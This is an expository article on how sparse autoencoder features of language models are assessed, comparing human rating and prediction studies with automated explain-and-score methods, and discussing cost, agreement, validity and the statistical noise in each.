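# Human Assessment and Automated Scoring of Sparse Autoencoder Features: Cost and Reliability

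## What a sparse autoencoder feature is and what there is to assess

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few active parts drawn from a very large set. Researchers call these parts features and hope that each one stands for something a person can understand, such as Arabic script or the mention of a deadline. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behavior by studying its internal workings. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions an SAE for GPT-4 with 16 million features and one for Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million. Roughly 12 million of the Claude 3 Sonnet features are live, meaning that they fire at all. These are too many to read through by hand, so people rate small samples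 and researchers leave the rest to automated scores. How far to trust the ratings or the scores depends first on exactly what they assess.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the model produces a list of numbers, and in some layers each number is the output of one neuron. A person can try to interpret a neuron by collecting the text on which it fires and looking for a common theme, but often there isn't one. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small language model that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

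The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) analyzed in very small networks. A network can store more concepts than it has neurons if it gives each concept its own direction (a particular combination of neurons) and lets the directions overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as the concepts are rare, because two rare concepts seldom occur on the same token. As a result, each neuron helps represent many concepts.

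Superposition may not be the only reason a neuron responds to several kinds of context. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a single on-off neuron and four kinds of context, each of which predicts a different next token. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one kind and about 0.7 if it fires for two. Training therefore favors the ambiguous neuron even without superposition.

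### How an SAE works

An SAE gives the same activity more units to spread over. Write x for the list of numbers at one token. The encoder computes one activation per feature:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)ᵢ

Here W, b and c are numbers fitted in training, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. The value fᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i: how strongly it fires on this token. For most features on most tokens it is zero. The decoder then rebuilds x from the few features that fired:

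x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each dᵢ is the direction that belongs to feature i. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activity. The second is a penalty on total activation, which pushes most activations to zero, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Using this method, Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features, though they did most of their detailed analysis on a run with 4,096. Many later SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations on each token. Some papers call a feature a "latent", and Shi and colleagues prefer that word because it leaves open whether the units match anything the model uses.

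### One feature, followed through some text

Take an invented feature and the activations it might have on five sentences.

| Passage | Activations above zero |
|---|---|
| The league postponed the final until Thursday. | "postponed" 8.7, "until" 2.9 |
| Her surgeon pushed the operation back a month. | "back" 5.2 |
| The trains are running late again. | "late" 1.1 |
| He restored the late king's garden. | "late" 0.3 |
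| The soup needs more salt. | none |

Anyone who looks at the top rows of the table will guess that the feature is about postponement. The bottom rows are less clear. A late train is similar to a postponed match because both are delayed, but a late king is dead and shares only the word "late" with the train.

If the feature fires on 3,000 tokens in a sample of 10 million, we can sort those activations from weakest to strongest and split them into ten groups of 300, called activation deciles. The highest decile would contain mostly text about postponements, while the lowest would contain mostly phrases like "the late king".

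Real features can look much like this. Bricken and colleagues studied one that fires on Arabic script, which they picked partly because its context is easy to define. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. It makes up 25% of the tokens on which the feature is barely active and 98% of those on which its activation is above 5. They argue that strong activations matter most because they change the model's predictions most. The argument is solid for their one-layer model, but they concede that it isn't conclusive for deeper ones.

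An explanation is a short written description of what a feature responds to or causes. For the invented feature, it could be "events moved to a later date". Most explanations describe the text that triggers a feature, but Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, report a feature that is easier to describe by its effect. It makes the model write words related to reputation, and the text that triggers it has no simple description.

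The choice of examples shapes the explanation. Someone who sees only the strongest examples, several of them from the sports pages, may write "postponed matches", while someone who sees examples from all ten deciles may write "words about time". Paulo and colleagues found that using only the top examples often produced crisp explanations that missed the rest of the distribution, and that sampling evenly from the deciles sometimes produced explanations too broad to mean much.

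### Three questions that papers run together

Assessors can ask whether a feature has a meaning that a person can grasp. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, count a feature as interpretable if a person can understand it intuitively and so tell text that activates it from text that does not. This standard does not require a written explanation of the feature. The postponement feature would meet it, but a feature that fired on both postponements and Korean text probably would not, however strongly it fired on each.

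We can also assess whether an explanation states a feature's meaning correctly. An explanation can be bad even when the feature is clear, as "sports fixtures" is, or accurate even when the feature is muddled, as "postponements, or Korean text" is. Paulo and colleagues treat an explanation as a rule that should separate activating passages from the others. If it sorts them badly, the explanation may be at fault or the feature may have no simple description, and a low score alone doesn't show which.

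Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, point out that having a single meaning is a property of one feature, whereas the quality of an SAE is a property of its whole set of features. They want each feature to stand for one concept, no two features to stand for the same concept, the set to cover all the concepts, every feature to fire at least sometimes, and few features to be active at once. An SAE with 4,000 clear features could still fail if 300 of them meant "postponed" and none meant "not".

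Averaging the scores of single features doesn't solve this problem. Across the SAEs that Zhang and Wang examined, which had between 4,000 and 128,000 features, the ten that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input. A plain average gives those ten features at most 0.25% of the weight, far less than their share of the activation.

### Why reconstruction error and sparsity settle none of them

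Reconstruction error and sparsity (usually the number of features active per token) take almost no computation, since training needs the first and controls the second. Neither measures the quality of explanations, because both are fixed before anyone writes one and would stay the same if the explanations were shuffled at random among the features.

Shi and colleagues use a geometric example to show why a feature may not have a meaning people can grasp. If two concepts have one neuron each and the two directions are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons fire for both concepts, but no information is lost, so perfect reconstruction is still possible. The sparsity penalty is meant to discourage such mixtures, but it seems to help only up to a point. At many places in the models tested, the Gated SAE needed about half as many active features as the standard SAE for the same quality of reconstruction,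 but human raters who did not know which SAE they were looking at found the two kinds of features about equally interpretable. More sparsity is also not always better. Shi and colleagues cite work in which too few active features produced blends of concepts that tend to occur together, and too many produced blends of another kind.

An SAE as a whole can be tested on artificial data, where the right answer is known. In an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues that the survey describes, the activity was a sum of 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, and the SAEs had the right number of features and the right sparsity. Two common designs accounted for about 67% of the variance in the activity but came close to only 3 of the 3,200 directions. A third design recovered 99.9% of them in the same setting, so this failure is avoidable, but nobody can check for it this way on a real language model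 because the true directions are unknown.

Choosing the SAE with the better reconstruction can mean choosing the one with worse features. One known fault is absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some cases it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead. For example, the postponement feature might not activate on postponed football matches because another feature represents them specifically. On the model Gemma-2-2B, an SAE design called Matryoshka cut a measure of absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 at the same sparsity, but it explained two percentage points less of the variance, so ranking by reconstruction would have favored the SAE with more absorption.

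Bricken and colleagues looked for an easily measured quantity they could use to judge whether their SAE was working, but found nothing satisfactory. They relied instead on a mixture of signals, including reading features by hand. Reconstruction error does not measure meaning, but it is consistent. When Chanin (2026) audited the field's standard measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reconstruction error separated one SAE from another more cleanly than any other kind of measure.

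### Agreement, repeatability and validity

Agreement is how similarly two assessors, human or automated, score the same features. If a person gives the postponement feature 0.9 and the muddled one 0.3, and a language model gives them 0.85 and 0.35, the two agree well. The level of agreement depends a good deal on how it is measured. *C²R* (2026), a paper on a new way of training SAEs, reports a user study in which three annotators repeated a task that GPT-5-mini had done, predicting whether features would activate. The model's predictions matched the human ones 97.3% of the time, while the scores derived from the two had a correlation of 0.74. Match rates are high whenever one answer is much more common than the other. Two assessors who say "no" to nearly every passage will match on nearly every passage, even if they never pick out the same activating one.

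Repeatability is whether a method gives a feature the same score when someone runs it again. If three runs on the postponement feature, each with a fresh draw of passages, give 0.82, 0.61 and 0.90, the method isn't very repeatable, and a gap of 0.1 between two features' scores means little.

Validity is whether a score measures what people take it to measure, which here is human-understandable meaning. If each feature were scored by the number of letters in its explanation, every rerun on the same explanations would give the same result and any two people would agree on it, but the score would be worthless as a measure of meaning. Chanin makes the same point about any arbitrary but repeatable function of an SAE's activations. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) notes that scores must still be consistent before anyone can claim they are valid. Agreement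 between a person and a language model doesn't guarantee validity either, because if both see only the top decile, they may agree that a feature is clear and both be wrong about the other nine deciles.

### The statistics

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Spearman correlation is the same measure computed on ranks, so only the order of the scores matters. Suppose a person rates four features 1, 2, 3 and 4, and an automated method gives them 0.50, 0.52, 0.54 and 0.95. Spearman is 1 because the order is identical, but Pearson is 0.82 because the last automated score is far above the line through the first three. A constant offset changes neither statistic, so a method that scores every feature 0.2 lower than people do can still correlate perfectly with them.

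Precision and recall describe yes-or-no decisions. For example, a scorer might be given the explanation "events moved to a later date" and 200 passages, 20 of which activate the feature. It picks 25 passages, and 15 of them are right. Precision is the share of picks that are right, 15 out of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of activating passages that the scorer found, 15 out of 20, or 0.75. The 81% figure for the Arabic feature is a recall, with "Arabic script" as the explanation and tokens in place of passages. Plain accuracy in the example would be 92.5%, which is misleadingly high because a scorer that always said "no" would get 90%.

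AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) applies when the scorer gives each passage a rating instead of a yes or no. It is the probability that a randomly chosen activating passage gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen non-activating one, with a tie counting as half. Chance performance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If two activating passages are rated 0.9 and 0.4, and three non-activating passages are rated 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the activating passage has the higher rating in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

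AUROC compares passages in pairs, so it doesn't reflect how rare the activating ones are, and for SAE features they are usually very rare. Suppose a feature fires on one token in 10,000, and a scorer flags every such token but also 1% of the rest. The scorer's AUROC is 0.995. Its precision is 99% on a test set where half the tokens are activating, but about 1% on ordinary text, where it flags about a hundred tokens wrongly for every one it flags correctly.

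## How people assess features, and why their judgement is the reference

Precision, recall and AUROC all compare answers with known correct answers. When the question is whether a passage activates a feature, anyone can get the correct answer by running the passage through the model. Running the model doesn't show whether a feature has a meaning that people can grasp, so someone has to ask them. Researchers generally treat people's understanding of a feature as the standard for checking every cheaper score.

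### The argument for a human standard

Researchers split a model's activity into features so that people can understand the model. A feature is therefore interpretable if people can understand it, just as handwriting is legible if people can read it. A language model might sort a feature's passages without a mistake, but that would be evidence of interpretability only if people could learn to sort them too.

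Paulo and Belrose call human evaluation the gold standard and accept a language model's judgements only insofar as they correlate strongly with people's. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) also treat interpretability as a human-centered property, so they measure it with people.

Bricken and colleagues gave a more practical reason in 2023, which was that they had no metric they trusted more than human judgement. That reason allows that someone might later find a better metric. The argument from the meaning of the word is stricter, because people would still have to compare any new metric with human judgement before trusting it.

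There is also some evidence that measures of explanation quality computed without people can be wrong. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) cites a comparison in which such measures did not match how people ranked the explanations.

Human judgement determines what a score should measure, but an individual rating can still be wrong. For example, a hurried rater can fail to understand a feature that they would understand with another ten minutes.

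### People accept explanations that are false

People may find patterns too easily. A rater who looks at ten passages, thinks "postponements" and calls the feature clear has found a satisfying explanation, but it may not be true.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) searched four collections of text for the sentences that most strongly activated neurons in BERT, an older language model. They showed that a neuron's top sentences can differ greatly between collections. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with a date and were about an event, and those from a collection of novels were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had used only one of the collections would have formed a clear but wrong idea of the neuron.

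Two annotators then looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing how they had been chosen. Some sets held the top sentences for one of 25 neurons, some held the top sentences for one of 33 random directions in the model's activity, and some held ten random sentences. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets, 82% of the random-direction sets and 14% of the random sentence sets. Across the four collections, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

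The result for random directions is worrying because there is no reason to expect a random direction to mean anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect largely to geometry. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest along any direction tend to come from the same neighborhood and share a topic. Each collection of text also occupies its own region, so the farthest sentences differ between collections. The annotators were mostly right that the ten sentences had something in common, but it would be a mistake to treat that as the meaning of the neuron.

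Replacing the annotators with a language model might not help, since it would read the same ten sentences. A better remedy is to ask people for predictions instead of opinions. If someone claims to understand a feature, we can show them new passages, ask which ones activate it, and check their answers against the model's actual activations. Someone who thought that neuron 221 was about songs would make poor predictions on passages from Wikipedia.

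People can also act on an interpretation and see whether the result is what they expected. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to recognize professions from biographies in which gender perfectly predicted profession. On balanced data, where gender did not predict profession, the classifier was right 61.9% of the time overall and 24.4% of the time on the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession. A person then read the SAE features that influenced the classifier and judged which ones were unrelated to profession. Removing those features raised the two accuracies to 88.5% and 76.0%, which probably would not have happened if the person's interpretations had been wrong. But this was one experiment on a very small model, and features about gender or nursing are among the easier ones to recognize.

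### Models may use concepts that people lack

Borowski and colleagues raise a different worry about networks that process images, which is that people may be unable to perceive the patterns these networks respond to. Adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for people to notice that still alter the network's answer, suggest that this is true of some patterns. They also cite work by Morcos and colleagues suggesting that easily understood units play a less important role in a network. In that case, scoring units by human judgement would give the highest scores to the least important ones.

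Human judgement measures whether a feature is interpretable, not how important it is. A feature that no person can understand should therefore get a low score, but the low score doesn't mean the feature is noise. To learn whether the model uses a feature, a researcher can remove it and see how the output changes, which requires no human rating.

It is also hard to show that people can't understand a feature. Bricken and colleagues found three features that fired on base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. One fired mainly on letters and another mainly on digits, but the third had no obvious rule. They noticed that it responded particularly to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces, so they decoded the strongest examples for each feature. Only the third feature's examples contained stretches of readable text, so it seems to respond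 to base64 that encodes ordinary text.

Anyone can understand this concept once it is explained, but hardly anyone could find it by looking at the strings. A rater with two minutes and no decoder would have called the feature meaningless. Human scores therefore depend on how much time and which tools the raters have, and some low scores only mean that nobody has worked the feature out yet. This objection weakens the case for quick ratings more than the case for using human judgement as the reference. One solved case doesn't show that every puzzling feature has a solution, and a researcher who failed to solve one would be less likely to write about it.

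### Word intrusion

The idea of testing understanding through prediction is older than SAEs. A topic model is a statistical model that finds topics in a collection of documents. Each topic gives some words a high probability and others a low one. Researchers used to judge topic models by how well they predicted unseen documents, and mostly assumed that the topics made sense to people.

Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, tested this with a task they called word intrusion. They took the five most probable words of a topic, added an intruder, shuffled the six words and asked people which one didn't belong. Most people quickly pick "apple" out of dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow. With car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue and Zaire, they can only guess. The intruder had to be improbable in the topic being tested, so that it wouldn't fit, but probable in another,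 so that people couldn't spot it just because it was rare.

The score of a topic is the share of people who find the intruder:

MP = (1/S) Σₛ 1(iₛ = ω)

Here S is the number of people, iₛ is the word that person s picked and ω is the intruder. The term 1(iₛ = ω) is 1 if person s picked the intruder and 0 otherwise. Eight people did each task, so a topic would score 0.75 if six of them found the intruder. Guessing gives a score of about 0.17.

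Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model on newspaper and Wikipedia articles. The correlated topic model generally predicted unseen documents best, but its topics did worst with people. Its low scores may partly reflect the test rather than bad topics, because the model allows topics to be related, and an intruder from a closely related topic may be hard to spot. Even so, the mismatch showed that good prediction does not guarantee topics that people find coherent.

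Some details of the design would matter for SAE features. Chang and colleagues removed proper nouns because their early trials had required too much encyclopedic knowledge. They also told people to focus on the meanings of words and ignore grammar and spelling. Under instructions like these, a feature that fires on plural nouns would look incoherent even if it fired reliably. Paulo and Belrose later adapted the task to SAE features, using four activating passages and one intruder, and took the test themselves on 56 features. They were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

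### Forced choice between images

In a forced-choice task, the participant must pick one of a fixed set of answers. Borowski and colleagues used this kind of task to study feature maps in a vision network. A feature map is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image. Each participant saw reference images for one map, typically nine that activated it strongly and nine that activated it least. The participant then chose which of two new photographs would activate the map more strongly.

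Ten participants chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs as references, and 82% of the time with synthetic images, which a computer had optimized to activate the map. Without references they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, so their accuracy came from the references. The synthetic images came from a popular and much admired method, and the photographs were meant only as a baseline. The participants' choices showed that the photographs were more useful, which an opinion survey would have left open because opinions about how understandable the synthetic images were varied greatly.

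The study used the most and least activating photographs as the two options to measure how well people could do at best. The percentages are therefore a kind of upper bound, and we can infer little from them about images that activate the map moderately.

Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task on a much larger scale, collecting more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people on 767 units in nine vision models. Thirty people judged each unit. The researchers hired participants through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, and everyone had to get through practice trials first. Each session of 40 real trials included five fairly obvious ones, so that the researchers could exclude people who weren't paying attention. They also excluded people who answered implausibly fast.

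With photographs as references, participants scored about 80% on units from all nine models. Neither bigger models nor more training data made the units easier to understand, and participants did slightly worse on the newest models than on one almost a decade old. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the extreme photographs with less extreme ones, accuracy dropped sharply. They published the responses, hoping others would use them to develop automated measures, and *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) soon replaced the participants in the task with measures of image similarity.

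Percentages from different tasks are not directly comparable, because the chance of a lucky guess differs. Suppose a person either knows the answer or guesses at random. A score of 80% with two options then means the person knew the answer 60% of the time and guessed right on half of the rest. A score of 65% with five options means the person knew it about 56% of the time. The scores differ by 15 points, although the person knew the answer only about 4 percentage points more often in the first task.

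### Human ratings of SAE features in 2023 and 2024

Three studies from these years asked people to rate SAE features rather than predict what would activate them. Ratings take less preparation, and raters can consider things that a prediction test leaves out, such as how specific an explanation is.

In the study by Bricken and colleagues, the only annotator was one of the authors, who scored features and neurons without knowing which were which. For each one, he first formed an interpretation from the text on which it fired and the tokens it made more likely to come next. He then gave points as follows.

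| What the annotator rated | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the strongly activating tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the tokens that the unit made more likely fit it | 0–3 |
| If some of those did not fit, whether the size of the effect separated them from the rest | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum is 14 rather than 15 because full marks in the third row leave nothing to rate in the fourth. The authors had come to distrust ratings based on top examples, so they divided each unit's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 intervals of equal width and had the annotator score intervals separately. The work was slow, and he scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons.

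The median feature interval scored 12 points and the median neuron scored 0, which means that the annotator could not form a hypothesis about it. The authors regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable, but called this threshold very subjective. The gap between 0 and 12 is too wide to attribute to one person's taste. But with only one rater, we can't tell whether a difference of two points would mean anything. The sample also left out 460 of the SAE's 4,096 features because they never fired or fired on fewer than one token in a million. The authors had the impression that almost none of the very rare features were interpretable, so the median of 12 describes the more interpretable part of the SAE.

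*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) reports the blinded comparison mentioned earlier, which tested whether features from Gated SAEs were harder to understand than those from standard (baseline) SAEs. Five raters judged 150 features from the model Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B. The raters saw the features in random order. For each feature, they tried to write an explanation, mainly of its strongest examples, and then answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether the feature was interpretable.

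Some raters are stricter than others, and some layers of a model are harder to interpret. The study controlled for both by comparing features in pairs. Each of the 171 pairs had one Gated and one baseline feature from the same place in the same model, and the same person judged both. A strict rater or a hard layer would therefore lower both scores. Counting "no" as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2, Gated features scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. That is a net gain of 13 steps, such as from "maybe" to "yes", in every hundred pairs.

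The result was p = 0.060, even with a one-sided test for an advantage of the Gated SAE. Neither model gave a clear result alone (p = 0.15 for Pythia and 0.13 for Gemma). The researchers concluded that Gated features are at least comparable to baseline ones but that they couldn't say whether they are better, which seems fair. Halving the width of the interval would have taken about four times as many features, or nearly 1,400, which shows roughly how much human work it takes to tell two decent SAEs apart.

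Marks and colleagues had raters score features of Pythia-70M on a scale from 0 to 100. The raters saw the tokens that activated a feature most strongly, the tokens whose probability changed most when the researchers removed the feature, and passages with the activations shaded. Some features were chosen at random. Others were the 30 with the largest effect on one of two tasks: choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, and recognizing professions from biographies.

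| How the researchers picked the units | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Largest effect on verb agreement | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Largest effect on recognizing professions | 36.0 | 81.5 |

Random features scored 20 points higher than random neurons, but the features behind the profession task scored 29 points higher than random features. How researchers pick features can therefore change the average more than switching from neurons to features does. A paper that shows only the features behind some interesting behavior will probably make the whole SAE look more interpretable than it is. The ratings are also mild evidence against the worry that understandable units are unimportant, since the features with large effects scored higher here. Marks and colleagues give only averages, with no measure of spread, so it is hard to tell how reliable the smaller differences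 are.

These studies rated early SAEs. In more recent work, people have often had a narrower role. Paulo and Belrose (2025) and *C²R* (2026) had people repeat a task that a language model had also done, to check the automated answers against human ones.

### Looking only at the strongest activations

Raters tend to see a feature's strongest examples first, and sometimes see only those. The Gated SAE study asked for explanations of the strongest examples in particular, and the best-known figures from the image studies come from the most extreme photographs. Bricken and colleagues warn that many neurons with several meanings appear to have just one if people look only at the top examples. Their annotator's scores showed a milder form of this effect in features, as his interpretations fit the stronger activation intervals better than the weaker ones. When Paulo and Belrose took their own intruder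 test, they were right 78% of the time on the highest deciles and 65% overall.

Sampling from all the deciles corrects for this bias toward strong activations, but it would not have prevented the mistake about neuron 221. Every decile comes from the same dataset, and a feature may activate for a different reason on another dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. Raters need to see both weaker activations and other kinds of text, but few human studies can include many examples of either.

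It is less clear how much the illusion affects SAE features. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied neurons and random directions, and used one activation per sentence, whereas an SAE gives one per token. Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a model whose weights they had randomly shuffled. Many of its features fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file", and the researchers could not find interpretations that made much sense for the rest. This suggests that people cannot read meaning into every SAE feature, but the evidence is limited because the inspection was informal and the researchers knew which model they were looking at.

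### Who does the rating

Marks and colleagues recruited their raters from the Slack channel of ARENA, whose members are machine learning researchers interested in AI safety. They call these raters crowdworkers, a term that usually means people without special training. They write that recruiting from ARENA certainly influenced the results and that ratings from a random sample of people would probably vary more.

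Even these raters often described a feature by the topic of its examples and overlooked the grammar. If a feature fires on plural nouns and the examples happen to come from political news, such a rater writes "text about politics" and may well rate the feature as highly interpretable. The rating could be right, since "plural nouns" is also a clear concept, but the explanation would be wrong. A preference for topics might also partly explain why features for recognizing professions scored so much higher than features for verb agreement.

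Expertise doesn't always matter. Borowski and colleagues compared people who knew about vision networks with people who didn't and found no significant difference, although they had only 23 participants. Comparing photographs takes little special knowledge, but judging text can take much more, as the base64 feature shows. Most raters would struggle to judge a feature for a programming language or Arabic poetry.

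The choice of rater also matters more when a feature is unclear. In the BERT experiment, the two annotators disagreed about whether a set of sentences had any pattern for only 8% of the neuron sets but 38% of the random sentence sets. A single rater's verdict is therefore fairly dependable when the pattern is strong and much less so when it is weak. Unfortunately, a researcher separating acceptable features from bad ones will mostly need verdicts on features near the boundary between the two.

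### How far chance moves a score

People are slow, so each feature usually gets only a few trials. In the human intruder test by Paulo and Belrose, it was mostly 10 to 20. Suppose that a person would find the intruder for a certain feature 65% of the time in the long run, and that we give this person 15 trials. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured score and the long-run one, is

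√(0.65 × 0.35 / 15) ≈ 0.12

or about 12 percentage points. Anything from 8 to 12 correct answers, a score of 53% to 80%, would be unremarkable, and in more than one run in six the score would fall outside even that range. Paulo and Belrose sort features into five grades of interpretability, each 20 points wide. With 15 trials, chance alone will put many features in the wrong grade.

The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of trials. The last column shows the smallest gap between two features' scores that would come up by chance less than one time in twenty if both features had a true accuracy of 65%.

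| Trials per feature | Standard error | Gap needed between two features |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17 points | 47 points |
| 15 | 12 points | 34 points |
| 30 | 9 points | 24 points |
| 100 | 5 points | 13 points |

Chang and colleagues collected 8 answers for each set of words, and Zimmermann and colleagues collected 30 for each unit. Hardly anyone can afford to collect 100 answers per feature for many SAE features.

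The formula assumes that the trials are independent, which is not quite true when one person answers them all. A person who has seen the same feature several times begins to recognize it, so their later answers are better. Paulo and Belrose mixed the features at random to reduce this effect. The formula also accounts only for random error. If a hundred raters all looked at the top ten Quora sentences for neuron 221, they would produce a very precise score for an interpretation that fails on Wikipedia text.

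The average score over many features is much more dependable than the score of any one of them. Suppose that 56 features get 15 trials each and that their true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 25 points. The standard error of the average is then about 3.7 points. Doubling the trials per feature would reduce it only to about 3.5, whereas using those extra trials to test twice as many features would reduce it to about 2.6. To estimate the average quality of an SAE, it is therefore better to test many features with few trials each, but judging one particular feature reliably requires more trials on that feature.

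## How automated scoring works

Answering 840 questions, 15 for each of 56 features, is tedious for a person but trivial for a language model. In automated scoring, a language model answers the questions and usually writes the explanations too. An explainer model reads passages on which a feature fires and writes a short explanation. A scorer model then uses the explanation to predict what the feature does on passages the explainer was not shown. The two can be copies of the same model. Better predictions earn a higher score, and the methods differ mainly in what the scorer has to predict.

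### From text to explanation

The pipeline first runs the language model and its SAE over a large body of text and records where each feature fires. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens from a public training corpus, cut into stretches of 256 tokens. The choice of text determines which features can be assessed, because a feature that never fires on one corpus may fire on another. In an SAE with 131,000 features for the model Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of the features in each layer never fired on this text, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. On a corpus closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired and 15% fired fewer than 200 times.

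The next step is to choose examples for the explainer. Paulo and colleagues gave it 40 passages of 32 tokens each. Each passage appears whole, with markers around the tokens on which the feature fired and a list of their activations underneath. For the invented postponement feature, one entry would be the sentence about the league, with markers around "postponed" and "until". Short passages keep the prompt manageable but leave out more distant context. If a feature fires on "Thursday" only when the text mentioned a cancelled match 100 tokens earlier, the passage won't include that mention, so the explainer can't identify the pattern.

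The explainer is instructed to describe concisely what the examples have in common, without listing possible explanations. Paulo and colleagues mostly used Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta. To compare alternatives, they used fuzzing, a test described below in which guessing scores 0.5. The median score was 0.76 for explanations by Llama 3.1 70B, 0.75 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.70 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. A person who explained 100 of the features scored 0.75. Increasing the number of examples from 10 to 40 raised the median from 0.73 to 0.76, but using 60 did not raise it further. Asking the explainer to reason step by step made almost no difference.

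The last step is the test on held-out text. In these comparisons, each feature had 100 activating passages, ten from each activation decile, and 100 non-activating ones.

### How the choice of examples changes the explanation

Examples can come from the top of a feature's activation range or from all of it, and either choice can work poorly. Paulo and colleagues describe two features with very different results. The explanations in the table are shortened, and both scores are shares of correct answers.

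| Feature | Examples given to the explainer | Explanation | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffers | Strongest only | The concept of a buffer that separates or protects things | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Buffers | Whole range | Words for buffers, zones or cushions, and also "buff" and "Buffy" | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Food | Strongest only | Descriptions of food, often leftovers | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Food | Whole range | Tokens next to prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity | 0.57 | 0.54 |

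The strongest examples of the buffer feature all fit a clear concept, so the explainer did not mention the television series *Buffy*. The weaker examples showed that the feature also fires on words that only look like "buffer". For the food feature, the weaker examples obscured the pattern, and the explainer gave a description that would fit nearly any English sentence.

Across more than 500 features, the differences were small. Explanations written from the strongest examples had median scores of 0.73 for fuzzing and 0.72 for detection, compared with 0.77 and 0.74 for explanations written from examples spread over the deciles. Sampling the deciles therefore seems the better default, although it can ruin an individual explanation, as it did for the food feature. Researchers could write one explanation each way and keep whichever scores better on held-out passages.

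The test examples also need to cover the feature's whole range of activations. *how a failed experiment broke and fixed my view on feature*, a LessWrong forum post, describes a comparison of ways to label features of the model Gemma 3 27B. The comparison used each feature's five strongest examples to write the label and the next ten strongest to test it. This test could not show whether a label fails on weaker activations.

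### Simulation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the explain-and-score approach at OpenAI, for neurons rather than SAE features. Their scorer is a simulator. It receives the explanation and a passage, and predicts the activation on every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the simulated activations s and the real ones a:

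ρ = Σₜ (sₜ − s̄)(aₜ − ā) / √( Σₜ (sₜ − s̄)² · Σₜ (aₜ − ā)² )

Here t runs over the tokens, and s̄ and ā are the averages. In "The league postponed the final until Thursday", the invented feature has an activation of 8.7 on "postponed" and 2.9 on "until". Suppose the simulator is given the explanation "events moved to a later date" and predicts 8 on "postponed", 4 on "Thursday" and zero elsewhere. It is wrong about "until" and "Thursday", but the correlation is still 0.80 because it got the largest activation about right.

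The class notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describe the original procedure. Bills and colleagues ran a version of GPT-2 over 50,000 texts, and GPT-4 explained each neuron from the 20 texts that activated it most. GPT-4 was also the simulator. Scoring on random text was difficult because many neurons rarely fire. If a neuron never fires in the sample, its activations are all zero and the correlation is undefined. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mixture of the most activating texts and random ones, which later work made the standard. This mixture guarantees some activations to predict, but it gives strong activations far more weight than they have in ordinary text.

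They also had a more demanding test, ablation scoring, which replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while the model runs. If the explanation is good, the model's predictions should hardly change. The score is

1 − E[JSD(simulated, real)] / E[JSD(average, real)]

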